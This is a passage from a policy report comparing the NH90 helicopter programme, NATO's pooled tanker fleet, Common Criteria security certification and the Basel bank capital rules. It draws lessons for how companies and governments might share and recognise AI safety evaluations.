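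Norway demanded its money back. NHIndustries (NHI) called the claims "legally groundless" and sought damages of its own, according to HeliOps. The two sides settled before trial, so no court decided who was at fault. The Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Settlement concerning the Norwegian NH90-program* announced in November 2025 that NHI would take back all the helicopters, spare parts and tools. NHI's *Settlement concerning the Norwegian NH90 program* puts the payment to Norway at €305 million, on top of about €70 million already paid under bank guarantees.

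Australia had expected to fly its MRH90s until 2040 but later brought the date forward to December 2024. On 28 July 2023, one crashed during an exercise, killing four people. Two months later, the government announced in the Australian Department of Defence's *Army helicopter fleet update* (2023) that the fleet would not fly again and that 40 Black Hawks would replace it. Australia's defence officials had recommended the Black Hawk in 2004. Kadidal, in *Australia to retire MRH90 Taipan fleet early*, attributes the timing to the four crash investigations, which would have taken too long. Shephard Media's *Australia decides to expunge entire MRH90 helicopter fleet* adds that the armed forces had been unhappy with the helicopter for years.

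### How much of the harm came from variants

Dalton's speech is the most direct evidence that the variants harmed the programme. He knew the programme well, but he was a dissatisfied customer whose own programme was five years behind schedule, and he did not estimate the damage. A trade publication's remark that the number of variants had "hampered" the programme adds little, since it includes no estimate either.

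Several facts suggest that poor support did more harm than the number of variants. Dalton himself said that Australia got the support it wanted once it put financial pressure on the manufacturer through a contract that paid by the flying hour. That contract didn't reduce the number of variants. According to Aloccio, Sweden's NH90s flew 60% more hours in 2024 than in 2022, after NHI worked on parts supply and maintenance. Σαρικάς (*Το «come back» των NH-90*, 2026) credits a new support contract and outsourced maintenance with bringing Greece's helicopters back into operation.

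NHI bought about 4,000 of Australia's spare parts, which Aloccio valued at roughly €250 million, for a pool that serves other countries. It also planned to pass on parts from Norway. NHI wouldn't have done this if the parts fitted only one country's version, so much of the NH90's hardware must still be common across versions.

An immature design and weak support probably explain most of the documented harm. Technical complexity can cause delays even without variants, and Heuninckx found that development delays depend more on complexity than on the number of countries involved. The variants still added to the problems, because certifying each design separately took engineers away from finishing others, and a retrofit that suited one country might need changes for the next. But going back to two versions in 1998 would not have kept the NH90 on schedule.

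The same caution applies to AI companies. If a company's safeguards fail, outsiders may blame the company for departing from what others do, even if the real problem was a poor test that a common framework would also have included.

### One configuration for new customers, and new versions for old ones

NHI tried to stop the number of variants from growing. At about the time of its 200th delivery, it offered future customers a single flexible configuration, developed for Qatar, according to Shephard Media's *NHI looks to standardise NH90 programme*. In 2015, Dalton urged NHI to "continue" its effort, which suggests that the effort had started by then.

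The offer came too late to change much. It didn't apply to countries that already had their own versions, and Qatar was still the most recent new customer when FlightGlobal looked at the programme in October 2024. Qatar had bought both a naval and a troop-carrying version, so even there the single configuration covered two kinds of helicopter.

Existing customers have kept asking for new versions. In July 2026 France received the first of 18 Standard 2 helicopters, which have better cameras, a place for a third crew member and larger rear windows for its special forces. Military Embedded Systems' *Electro-optical and digital cockpit upgrades equip French NH90 helos for special operations* (2026) reported that Spain joined that programme in December 2025 and ordered 31 helicopters with a similar configuration. But El Español's *Airbus prepara una nueva generación del NH90 para España* (2026)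 calls the Spanish configuration Standard 3 Plus, and the Spanish navy's helicopters will have a different one, with folding rotor blades and stronger landing gear. Airbus has also studied an anti-submarine variant for the navy. In the same article, Airbus's manager for the programme in Spain praises the NH90 as a common platform whose users can lend each other parts.

Spain had 33 NH90s in October 2026 and plans to have 76. In November it approved a €996 million contract to support and modernise the fleet, according to El Español's *El Gobierno encarga a Airbus Helicopters la modernización de la flota NH90* (2026). Aviation Week's *NHIndustries Seeks Buyers For Abandoned Norwegian NH90 Helos* reports that NHIndustries is looking for new owners for Norway's 14.

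The NH90 has one large shared upgrade, Block 1, also called Software Release 3. It first flew on 21 July 2026 in an Italian naval helicopter, according to Naval Today's *First NH90 Block 1 helicopter completes maiden flight* (2026). It includes a new data link, sonar and navigation equipment, and covers both the land and naval versions. Joint upgrades matter because, as Heuninckx points out, national versions that are similar at first soon become very different if each country modifies its own.

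The number of helicopters that will get Block 1 is still undecided. In 2024, NHI spoke of more than 200, which would be about a third of all those ordered. If the rest stay as they are, the common upgrade will create another difference within the fleet. The next upgrade, Block II, has no agreed content yet, and NHI doesn't expect it before 2035.

### How the tanker fleet kept one version

European countries were short of tankers in 2012, when ten of them signed a letter of intent to address the shortage. In 2016 the Netherlands took the lead and started a fleet with Luxembourg. In *Success with cooperative EU-NATO defence acquisitions*, Weidmann, Saiz-Padilla and Polman describe how the arrangement worked. They managed the fleet for the three agencies involved, so they aren't neutral, but they criticise the decision to split the work between two of the agencies without putting one in charge.

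The European Defence Agency helped the interested countries agree on what they needed before the buyers approached the manufacturer, and the requirements stayed stable after that. They chose the Airbus A330 MRTT, a converted airliner that several other countries already used. Every aircraft in the fleet has the same configuration, and any country that joins has to accept it.

NATO's Support and Procurement Agency owns the aircraft on the members' behalf. Each member's share of the costs depends on how many flying hours it pays for each year. Members such as the Netherlands and Germany have no aircraft of their own in the fleet to modify, so a member that wanted a different radio or seating plan would have to persuade the others to change the whole fleet.

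The members also didn't ask for work in proportion to what they paid. Airbus assembles the airliner in Toulouse and converts it near Madrid, and neither France nor Spain belongs to the fleet. Weidmann and colleagues point out that OCCAR, which handled the purchase, rules out such demands in the programmes it manages. But OCCAR's members still want work for their industries. Under the balancing rule Heuninckx describes, a country that gets little work from one OCCAR programme can expect more from another.

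### What a new member gets and gives up

Germany and Norway joined the tanker fleet in 2017, Belgium in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed a letter of intent about the fleet on 5 June 2025, according to Janes, and Sweden and Denmark became members later that month. In July 2026 NATO announced that Finland would also join (Jennings, *NATO Summit 2026*, 2026).

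A new member signs the common agreement and commits to a number of flight hours. Sweden has 200 a year from 2026 and can buy more, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden Formally Joins NATO's Air Refueling Fleet*. It could use the fleet as early as 2025, without waiting for a new aircraft. But it has no aircraft of its own, no promise of work for Swedish companies and no say over the configuration, which others have already chosen.

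The older members also give something up. All members have equal rights, however much they pay, so the Netherlands formally has no more rights than a country that buys a few hundred hours. When Sweden and Denmark joined, the agency ordered two more aircraft to bring the fleet to 12, but Airbus will deliver them only in 2028 and 2029 (Airbus, 2025). Until then, eight countries share a fleet sized for six. In return, the older members get new contributors to the fixed costs and a planned forward base in Denmark. NATO Allied Air Command's *Sweden and Denmark bolster NATO air mobility by joining Multinational MRTT Unit* (2025) says the base will help the alliance's northern members.

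The tanker fleet's rule on joining also lets existing members refuse a variant. A country that wants changes has to ask before it joins, when the members can turn it away. NH90 customers, by contrast, asked for changes while NHI was trying to win their orders.

Belgium and six countries outside the tanker fleet plan a similar pool for the Airbus A400M, a military transport aircraft. Jennings describes a looser arrangement, in which some countries may own and operate aircraft together while others share only services such as maintenance, training or procurement. Its members may therefore end up sharing less than the tanker fleet's members do.

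### Where the comparison is unfair to the NH90

The tanker was easier to start because Airbus had already designed the airliner and other air forces had already found faults in the conversion. NHI had to develop a new helicopter while its customers were changing their orders. The Australian auditors concluded that buying a helicopter only after it was certified and in full production had clear advantages. If the tanker countries had ordered a new design, they could have received it years late even if they had agreed on one version.

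The tanker fleet's members also had much more similar needs. Refuelling a Dutch fighter is much like refuelling a German one, whereas hunting submarines from a frigate has little in common with flying a minister to a meeting. In the simple model of tailoring, the gain *g* from a separate tanker is small, so the members had little reason to push for one.

Pooling works best for countries that need only part of an aircraft. Sweden's 200 tanker hours a year are fewer than the roughly 280 hours Norway wanted from each of its 14 NH90s. Sharing saves a great deal for a country that needs one tanker for a few weeks a year. Pooled ownership was never a realistic alternative for the whole NH90 fleet, because a country that needs a dozen helicopters every day, often on its own ships, would gain much less from it.

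The countries in the tanker fleet also chose to join it, and those that insisted on a different aircraft stayed out, which partly explains the harmony among the members. Weidmann and colleagues call the fleet a success but give no figures for its costs or availability.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a group can keep one configuration as it grows if newcomers have to accept it and no member owns a separate piece of it. The tanker fleet grew from two member countries to eight in nine years on those terms, though they might have been harder to keep with a less mature product.

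The closest AI equivalent to the shared tanker fleet would be a testing body that owns one set of safety tests and sells companies the use of it. A small developer that can't afford its own testers is in a similar position to Sweden, which needs a tanker only occasionally. OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models constantly and would have less reason to give up their own methods. The shared tests would also be less mature than the tanker, which is a converted airliner. Companies still disagree about what a dangerous capability is, so the first members should expect to replace their tests more than once, much as early NH90 customers had to send their helicopters back.

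## Common Criteria and the recognition of foreign security tests

The tanker fleet has one configuration because no member owns an aircraft to modify. Governments that test the security of IT products use a looser arrangement, mutual recognition, in which they accept each other's evaluations. Without it, a company that sells the same firewall to the German, Japanese and US governments might have to pay for three evaluations.

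Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. Governments that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) also recognise each other's certificates. The arrangement had 36 member countries in August 2025, according to the CCRA's *News and Events*. But in 2014 the members cut back what they recognise automatically, and the United States and the European Union now use the standard quite differently.

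### From protection profile to certificate

An evaluation often starts from a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. The manufacturer then writes a security target, which states how its firewall meets those requirements and which parts of it the evaluation will cover. A manufacturer can also write a security target without a profile, which gives it much more control over what the evaluators check.

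Next, an approved laboratory examines the design documents, tests the firewall's functions and looks for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The laboratory reports to a certification body, often a government agency, which reviews the work and issues the certificate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* explains that a certification report and the security target must accompany the certificate. A buyer abroad can therefore check what the evaluation covered.

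Some CCRA members issue certificates (18 did in March 2023), and the others only accept them. This limits how many foreign examiners each member has to trust.

The standard defines seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL 1, the cheapest, to EAL 7, the most stringent. They measure how thoroughly evaluators have checked the manufacturer's claims. India's certification scheme, Common Criteria India, cautions that a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security. For example, a firewall can earn a high level even if its manufacturer makes only modest claims, provided evaluators check them thoroughly.

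### Why the members narrowed recognition

Before 2014, members recognised certificates for the requirements of EAL 1 to 4, according to the testing laboratory atsec (2012). The revised arrangement, ratified on 8 September 2014, covers certificates based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together. For certificates without such a profile, it covers only the requirements up to EAL 2 and those on how manufacturers fix flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI.

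Certificates at EAL 3 or above still have some value abroad. According to the CCRA's *Certified Products*, members should treat them as EAL 2 if they don't use a collaborative profile. A German EAL 4 certificate without such a profile therefore counts as EAL 2 in Japan.

The members set out their reasons in 2012, when the Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* advocated better security in ordinary commercial products without a severe effect on their price or availability. To achieve this, it called for evaluations with comparable and reproducible results and proposed basing recognition on the "achievable common level" of the joint profiles. All the members agreed to write joint profiles, but two objected to the EAL 2 limit for other certificates, according to the CCRA's summary of the meeting.

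A likely reason for the limit is that evaluators rely more on their own judgement at higher levels, where they study a product's design and source code in more detail. Two laboratories can then reach different verdicts on the same product unless a profile specifies what to test and how. The members kept mutual recognition where they could expect similar results and let each country decide how to treat other evaluations.

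Under the CCRA's rules, a member may also refuse to recognize a certificate for a product that will protect classified information, though only for that use.

### The American route

In October 2008, the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), still accepted products for evaluation if they followed a US government profile or aimed for EAL 4. It later moved to profiles with requirements chosen for each type of product, partly because evaluations at higher levels were slow and expensive, according to the consultancy Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*.

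NIAP now requires "exact conformance" to a profile it has approved. The manufacturer must meet all the profile's requirements and can add only options the profile provides. This makes two firewalls easier to compare, but it also means a good foreign certificate may be of little use for selling to the US government. For example, a certificate at EAL 2 without an approved profile falls within the recognition arrangement but doesn't meet NIAP's rule.

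US policy ties purchases to that rule. NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023) quotes a policy that commercial security products for national security systems must meet NIAP's requirements and, where applicable, pass a separate US validation of their cryptography. The National Security Agency adds requirements for products that protect classified information. Its *CSfC Components List* requires some profile options that are voluntary for NIAP's ordinary product list.

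### The European route

European countries had their own recognition agreement, SOG-IS, which covered more demanding tests of some products than the CCRA did. Its members wrote detailed common methods for testing smart cards and devices such as payment terminals, where a tamper-resistant casing protects the electronics. These methods covered how to rate the difficulty of an attack and what skills a laboratory needs. Because they shared these methods, members could accept each other's results even for tests against highly skilled attackers.

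The EU has now turned this cooperation into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, a certification scheme for the whole Union, after the European Commission had warned that separate schemes could fragment the market. EUCC certificates have two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attack the evaluators consider. In February 2025, the Swedish, German and other national schemes stopped taking new applications for products the EUCC covers. They had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way.

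The regulation also requires a certification body that wants to depart from a common test method to justify this to its national authority, and the body can't issue the certificate until the authority decides. If the authority approves, it must notify a group of representatives from all the member states. Peers also assess each certification body that works at the "high" level at least every five years. Governments can therefore see where other countries have departed from the method and check whether those countries' certifiers are too lenient.

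A common European scheme could have damaged mutual recognition with countries outside the EU. A draft of the regulation required member states to end their participation in the CCRA for products the EUCC covers. Eurosmart (2023), an association of digital security companies, objected that the draft left no transition period in which countries could issue certificates under both the old and new schemes. The final regulation lets member states continue existing arrangements with non-EU countries for a limited time, with the aim of eventually replacing them with new agreements.

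### What members still accept in 2026

CCRA members still recognise certificates within the limits set in 2014. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, EU countries in the arrangement still accept certificates from outside the Union, and members outside the Union accept EUCC certificates on certain conditions. Little changes if the EUCC certificate comes from a European public body entitled to issue CCRA certificates. If a private company issues it, the national authority must supervise that particular certification before other CCRA members will recognise the certificate.

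ENISA calls this a "short-term solution" and says that full mutual recognition between the two systems does not yet exist. To get it, a country outside the EU would have to sign an agreement with the Union. It would also need, among other things, an independent public supervisor that can impose penalties and, for the "high" level, a joint system of peer assessment. The EU has replaced many national variants with one, but may have made mutual recognition with the rest of the world harder.

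### One firewall in two markets

Suppose a manufacturer has its firewall evaluated in Sweden under the EUCC and then wants to sell it to US defence agencies. To make the sale as easy as possible, it chooses a collaborative profile that NIAP has also approved.

| Evidence | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests against the joint profile | Reused |
| Security target and certification report | Reused if they meet the exact-conformance rule |
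| Functions outside the Swedish evaluation | Added if they are central to how the firewall is marketed |
| Search for known vulnerabilities | Repeated in part if NIAP's search terms differ |
| Cryptography | Validated separately where US rules require it |
| Options needed for classified use | Added unless the first evaluation included them |

A manufacturer that plans ahead can include many of the American requirements in the Swedish evaluation. By atsec's count, 52 products from the more than 238 evaluations it completed under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes are on NIAP's product list. These listings show that the route works. They represent about a fifth of the evaluations, but this isn't a success rate because many of the other manufacturers may never have applied to NIAP. Atsec doesn't say how much extra work the 52 products needed.

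Using an American certificate in Europe could be harder than using a European one in the United States. Under the EUCC, a laboratory may reuse results from earlier European certifications, including those under the old national schemes, but the regulation doesn't list American evaluations among them. A US certificate can still satisfy a European buyer who accepts CCRA certificates, but a buyer who insists on an EUCC certificate may force the manufacturer to repeat much of the work.

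The savings from recognition depend on how much work each country repeats. If one evaluation costs 1 unit and each further country repeats a share *r* of it, evaluation for *n* countries costs 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. For five countries, the total is 1.8 if each further country repeats 20% of the work, 3.4 if each repeats 60%, and 5 if there is no recognition. Recognition by all 36 CCRA members could therefore save a manufacturer very little if each member added enough tests of its own.

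### Evidence on cost and delay

Good figures for *r* or for the total saving are hard to find. NIAP promises manufacturers that profile-based evaluations will be faster and cheaper, but its brochure gives no numbers, and NIAP is promoting its own programme. atsec argued in 2012 that a customer who demands an evaluation outside the CCRA will have to pay for the whole certification, since the manufacturer can't use the result elsewhere. Eurosmart (2019) complained that a study by the consultancy PwC had overestimated the cost of certification, but Eurosmart also represents companies with an interest in the answer.

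The delays are easier to document. The group responsible for the joint profile for printers and copiers published its first draft for public review in September 2021 and the finished profile in October 2022, after several rounds of comments. The EUCC took longer. ENISA prepared a first version in 2020, the Commission adopted the scheme in 2024, and France issued the first two certificates in spring 2025 (ENISA, *First EUCC Cybersecurity Certificates Set Sails from France*, 2025). Some of this time went into reaching agreement among many governments, which a common scheme requires.

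### Do certificates measure security or paperwork?

Critics have long complained that a manufacturer could earn an impressive certificate without showing that its product was secure. *EAL Certification is Dead*, published by Forum Systems, a company that sells security products, describes how a manufacturer would draw a narrow boundary around the part to be evaluated, then advertise a high assurance level without mentioning the boundary. Even if the evaluators did their work perfectly, the buyer would know little about the rest of the product.

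Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 because it thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and because few British buyers or developers wanted such evaluations. Britain still accepts foreign certificates.

Defenders reply that the rules have changed. Profiles now leave manufacturers much less choice of scope. In February 2025 NIAP also began requiring evaluations to cover a product's "core functionality", the main purpose for which the manufacturer markets it. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* says the aim is to narrow the gap between the product the laboratory evaluates and the one customers buy. NIAP tightened its rules on known vulnerabilities in May 2025, according to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*. In Europe, every EUCC evaluation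 must include independent functional tests and a vulnerability assessment, so documents alone aren't enough.

These changes address the complaint about narrow scope fairly well, but they don't show whether certified products suffer fewer successful attacks than similar uncertified ones. A lower attack rate would be much better evidence of security than the number of requirements a product meets.

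### What carries over to AI evaluations

The most useful lesson for AI is that testers can accept each other's results only as far as they agree on how to test. SOG-IS members accepted each other's most demanding smart-card tests because they had agreed in detail on how to attack a smart card. The larger CCRA group cut recognition back to EAL 2 where it had no joint profiles. AI companies and governments that want to accept each other's safety tests would need something like a protection profile for each danger, specifying the tasks, the tools the model can use and the score that counts as a failure. Government AI institutes have run joint tests, but these do not commit them to accepting each other's verdicts.

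The problem of scope also applies to AI evaluations. A company could test a model without the tools it sells alongside it and report a low level of danger. A rule like NIAP's, which ties the evaluation to what the company markets, would prevent the most obvious cases. Governments will probably also keep some tests to themselves, as they do for products that protect classified information, because tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks may draw on secret information.

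The certificates themselves will be much harder to copy. An EUCC certificate is normally valid for up to five years, and the products sold under it must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. AI companies often replace a model within months and can change its safeguards or tools even sooner. A December 2025 amendment to the EUCC, listed in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), deals with certifying product series and keeping assurance when a product changes. But a new version of a firewall usually has a list of changes that an evaluator can check one by one, whereas further training can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend and can't list.

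AI tests are also less settled than those for firewalls or smart cards. The same model can score higher when evaluators give it better instructions or more attempts, so two competent laboratories may disagree about what it can do. The joint profile for printers took 13 months from first draft to publication. If a joint AI profile took as long, some of its tests could be too easy for new models by the time it came out. An AI recognition agreement would therefore need to replace its tests quickly and to have certificates expire when the model or its safeguards change substantially.

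## Basel bank capital rules and their national versions

Bank supervisors have agreed on the minimum capital that large international banks must have, rather than accepting one another's certificates as Common Criteria members do. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Banks find it an expensive way to fund themselves, so a country that requires less of it helps its own banks compete, and other countries may feel pressure to lower their requirements too.

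The Basel accords set minimum capital requirements for banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, published the first accord in 1988 and the second in 2004. It began Basel III after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and finished it in 2017. Each member writes the rules into its own law and may make them stricter. The accords are not treaties, and the Committee does not fine members that weaken the rules.

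### Why the same loans can give different capital ratios

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. To calculate those, the bank multiplies each loan or bond by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier borrowers. Suppose a bank has €70 million in government bonds, €200 million in mortgages and €130 million in loans to companies, with risk weights of 0%, 35% and 100%. Its risk-weighted assets, in millions of euros, are

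0 × 70 + 0.35 × 200 + 1.00 × 130 = 200.

If the bank has €20 million of capital, its ratio is 20/200, or 10%. The Basel minimum is 8%, before extra buffers, so this bank needs at least €16 million.

Another bank with the same loans could report a different ratio because its country has changed the text of the rules. If €50 million of the company loans go to small businesses, and the country cuts their risk weight by a quarter, risk-weighted assets fall to €187.5 million and the ratio rises to 10.7%.

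Banks' own risk models are the other source of divergence. Basel I prescribed fixed weights for broad classes of loans. Basel II let a bank, with its supervisor's permission, estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan it would then lose. If a bank's model gives average weights of 15% for mortgages and 60% for company loans, its risk-weighted assets fall to 108 and its capital ratio rises to 18.5%, even though its capital and loans are unchanged.

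### How the Committee grades national rules

The Committee has supervisors from other countries review each member's rules to find changes to the text. A Canadian official led the 2014 review of the European Union, with experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. They compared EU law with 14 components of the Basel framework, graded each as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and gave the EU an overall grade.

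The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) explains that the grades depend on how much a deviation affects banks' capital ratios, or could affect them later. The reviewers used a sample of 20 banks. The EU had to show that a deviation was immaterial, and it couldn't offset a weak rule with a strict one elsewhere. But the reviewers never saw the individual banks' data. The European Banking Authority, an EU body, did the calculations from that data, and the reviewers accepted its quality in good faith. They also judged only the written rules, without checking whether banks followed them.

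At the same time, the Basel Committee published *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*, which covers 13 components because the US had left out one optional method.

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |

The EU and the US did about equally well on individual components, with 12 of 14 in the top two grades for the EU and 11 of 13 for the US. Yet the EU's overall grade was "materially non-compliant", and Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* points out that no other jurisdiction reviewed by then had failed. The difference probably comes from which components received lower grades. In the US, they were securitisation, where banks bundle loans into securities, and the standard method for trading risks. In the EU,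 they included banks' own models of credit risk, which is by far the largest part of most banks' capital requirements.

That component failed largely because the EU let banks that use their own models keep some loans on the standard weights permanently, including loans to governments. The other failure concerned derivatives. Basel III requires capital against the loss a bank suffers when the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, but the EU had exempted trades with several kinds of customer. The EU had also lowered the weights on loans to small businesses, which the reviewers called a departure from "the letter and the spirit" of the Basel minimum.

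The EU replied that it could hardly justify changing the derivatives rule while the Committee was revising the Basel version. It expected guidelines due by 2018 to limit the permanent exemption for government loans over time. On several other points, including how to treat mortgages, it thought the reviewers had misread the Basel text.

According to the Basel Committee, the EU addressed several of the review's initial findings before the report came out. The Committee has since finished revising the derivatives rule, but Regulation (EU) 2024/1623, which brought the final Basel III package into EU law, kept both of the EU's main departures, the exemptions and the small-business discount.

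### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

The peer reviews could not measure how much the results of banks' own models differ, so the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to assess a common list of borrowers, using data from June 2012. Seventeen of the banks were European, seven were North American and eight were from Asia and Australia. An earlier report in the same series, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), describes the exercise.

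The list contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. For each borrower, a bank estimated the probability of default and, if it used the more advanced type of model, the share of the loan it would lose in a default. Banks were to rate only borrowers they had dealings with, so that their answers would be the estimates they used to calculate their capital. The sets of borrowers they rated therefore overlapped only partly, with one bank rating 727 of the companies and another 17.

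Using the same borrowers removes most of the legitimate reasons for different weights. Across a larger group of 67 banks, the average risk weight ranged from 11% to 62%, but the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit-risk weights to differences in what the banks held. A bank that mostly holds mortgages to safe customers should have lower weights than one that lends to struggling companies.

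The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was, especially about how much they would lose if it defaulted. For many of the government borrowers, the middle half of the loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. If one bank expects to lose 20% of a loan in a default and another expects to lose 50%, the second needs two and a half times as much capital for it, other things being equal. When the Committee replaced every bank's loss estimates with the median, the spread in risk weights shrank by about 70% for government borrowers and 45% for bank borrowers. It shrank less when the Committee did the same with the default probabilities.

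This is partly because governments and large banks rarely default, so banks have few past losses to learn from. Some used expert judgement instead, and some applied data on medium-sized companies to very large ones.

To show how the disagreement affected capital ratios, the Committee supposed that each bank reported a ratio of 10% and then recalculated it with the median weights. Of the 32 banks, 22 stayed between 9% and 11%. Two would have fallen below 9%, the lower of them to 7.8%. The other eight would have risen above 11%, the highest to 11.8%, because their own weights were more cautious than the median. That is some evidence against the idea that banks mainly use their models to understate risk.

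A bank's closeness to the median is not strong evidence that its risk estimates are accurate, because the median bank may itself be too optimistic. The Basel Committee conceded that nobody knows the true level of risk, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake that most banks share. For loans to companies and other banks, all but two of the participating banks had lower risk weights on average under their own estimates than under the standard method. For loans to governments, 20 banks had higher weights under their own estimates. The European rule that lets banks keep government loans on standard weights can therefore save them capital.

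The recalculated ratios are also rough. They cover only loans to governments, banks and companies, which make up about 40% of these banks' risk-weighted credit. They also depend on the borrowers on the list being typical, but the list covered less than a tenth of the average bank's company lending. If banks differ as much on their other loans, the effect on their ratios would be much larger.

The Committee considered publishing benchmarks and restricting banks' estimates, but it did not want to remove all the variation. If every bank measured risk the same way, they might all sell the same assets at once in a crisis.

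### A limit on what a bank's own model can save

In 2017 the Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits the result of a bank's model without restricting the model itself. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. In the earlier example, the standard weights give 200 and the bank's own model gives 108. Since 72.5% of 200 is 145, the bank must use 145.

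| Method | Risk-weighted assets (€ million) | Capital ratio | Capital needed at 8% (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 200 | 10.0% | 16.0 |
| Standard weights with small-business discount | 187.5 | 10.7% | 15.0 |
| Bank's own model | 108 | 18.5% | 8.6 |
| Bank's own model with output floor | 145 | 13.8% | 11.6 |

The floor removes a little under half of what the model would have saved this bank. But a bank at the floor has less reason to avoid risk than it would under the model alone. This bank could replace some of its loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight, and its requirement wouldn't rise until the model's result passed 145.

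National changes to the Basel text weaken the output floor as well. If the country also applies its small-business discount when it calculates the floor, the result drops from 145 to about 136. Because the floor is calculated from the standard weights, it can make banks' results comparable across countries only to the extent that those weights are.

### The final rules in late 2026

The EU began applying most of the final package in January 2025. It is raising the output floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief beyond that. At the 2026 level of 55%, the example bank's floor is 110, barely above the 108 from its own model. The EU has also postponed the new rules for trading risks, most recently to 2027, partly because other countries were late.

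In January 2025 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the British version to 1 January 2027 because it wanted to see what the United States would do.

The United States still had no final rules at the start of December 2026. Its banking agencies published a first proposal in July 2023 and a new one in March 2026, which the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls the second full attempt. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told a congressional committee that the rules would be ready soon. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that she expects to finish before the end of the year, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed gave no specific date.

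The American proposal goes further than the output floor in limiting banks' use of their own models. The largest US banks currently calculate their requirement twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains that banks with at least $700 billion in assets would instead make a single calculation using standardised methods, including for credit risk. An American bank with the loans in the example would then have to count 200, and a European one 145 once the output floor is fully in force, even if both used the same standard weights.

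The proposal has also become much easier on the banks. According to EconoTimes, the 2023 version would have raised capital requirements by 16% for the affected banks, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest ones. Portfolio reports that the March 2026 version would cut requirements for the big Wall Street banks by about 5%. These figures cover different groups of banks, so they show only the direction of the change. A cut doesn't necessarily take the US below the Basel minimum, since a country can start from stricter rules.

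Banks are still asking for changes to the proposal. It would require them to hold capital for 10% of the unused part of credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as credit cards. They now need none for this unused credit. Banks argue that the change would force them to offer less credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel these lines in a crisis. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued over the proposal and accuses Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate it. The Fed has asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

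### Did the published grades keep the rules common?

National laws kept much of the Basel text. In 2014 the EU and the US together had 23 of 27 components in the top two grades. Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada had already passed their reviews, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). The EU maintained that every bank in the sample was well capitalised even after correcting for its departures from Basel, and the reviewers agreed that most major EU banks were well above the Basel minimum.

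The record can also be read less favourably, because the EU and the US were among the members that departed from the common text. At the time, the EU was home to 14 of the 30 banks that regulators considered most important to the global financial system, and the US to eight. A lenient rule in either place affects far more of the system than one in Singapore. The EU kept its small-business discount for a decade after the failing grade, and the US was still working on its final rules nine years after the Committee agreed on them. When the US delayed, Britain and the EU postponed parts of their own versions. The largest members, like the US Air Force in the fighter programmes, lose relatively little by leaving the common text.

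Both readings fit the evidence if grades mainly reduce departures that matter little to the country making them. The EU corrected some departures during the review but kept those that favoured its small businesses and its banks' customers. In the simple model of tailoring, a published grade makes a variant visible without reducing the gain *g* from having it. The grades may still have prevented other departures. The Committee only began publishing them in 2012, so there are no earlier grades for comparison.

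### Banks' risk models and AI companies' tests

A bank that estimates lower risks needs less capital, so it has much the same conflict of interest as an AI company that tests its own models. The 2013 exercise suggests a way to tell a safer product from a more lenient test. Several AI companies could run their own tests on the same openly available models and publish the results. If they ranked the models in the same order but disagreed about how dangerous each one was, as the banks did with borrowers, a common scale might solve much of the problem. If they also disagreed about the order, their tests probably measure different things.

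AI companies would have even less data to check their risk estimates against, because none has a record of AI-caused catastrophes. Banks have decades of records on ordinary loans, yet they still disagreed widely about the risk of lending to governments, which seldom default. The median of a few AI companies' results would therefore be a poor guide to the true danger. If a test missed a dangerous skill at every company, the results would agree and could give false reassurance.

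Supervisors also had powers over the banks that few outsiders have over AI companies. They could approve or reject a bank's model, collect confidential data and visit 12 of the participants to ask about their answers. An AI version of the exercise would depend much more on what companies chose to share.

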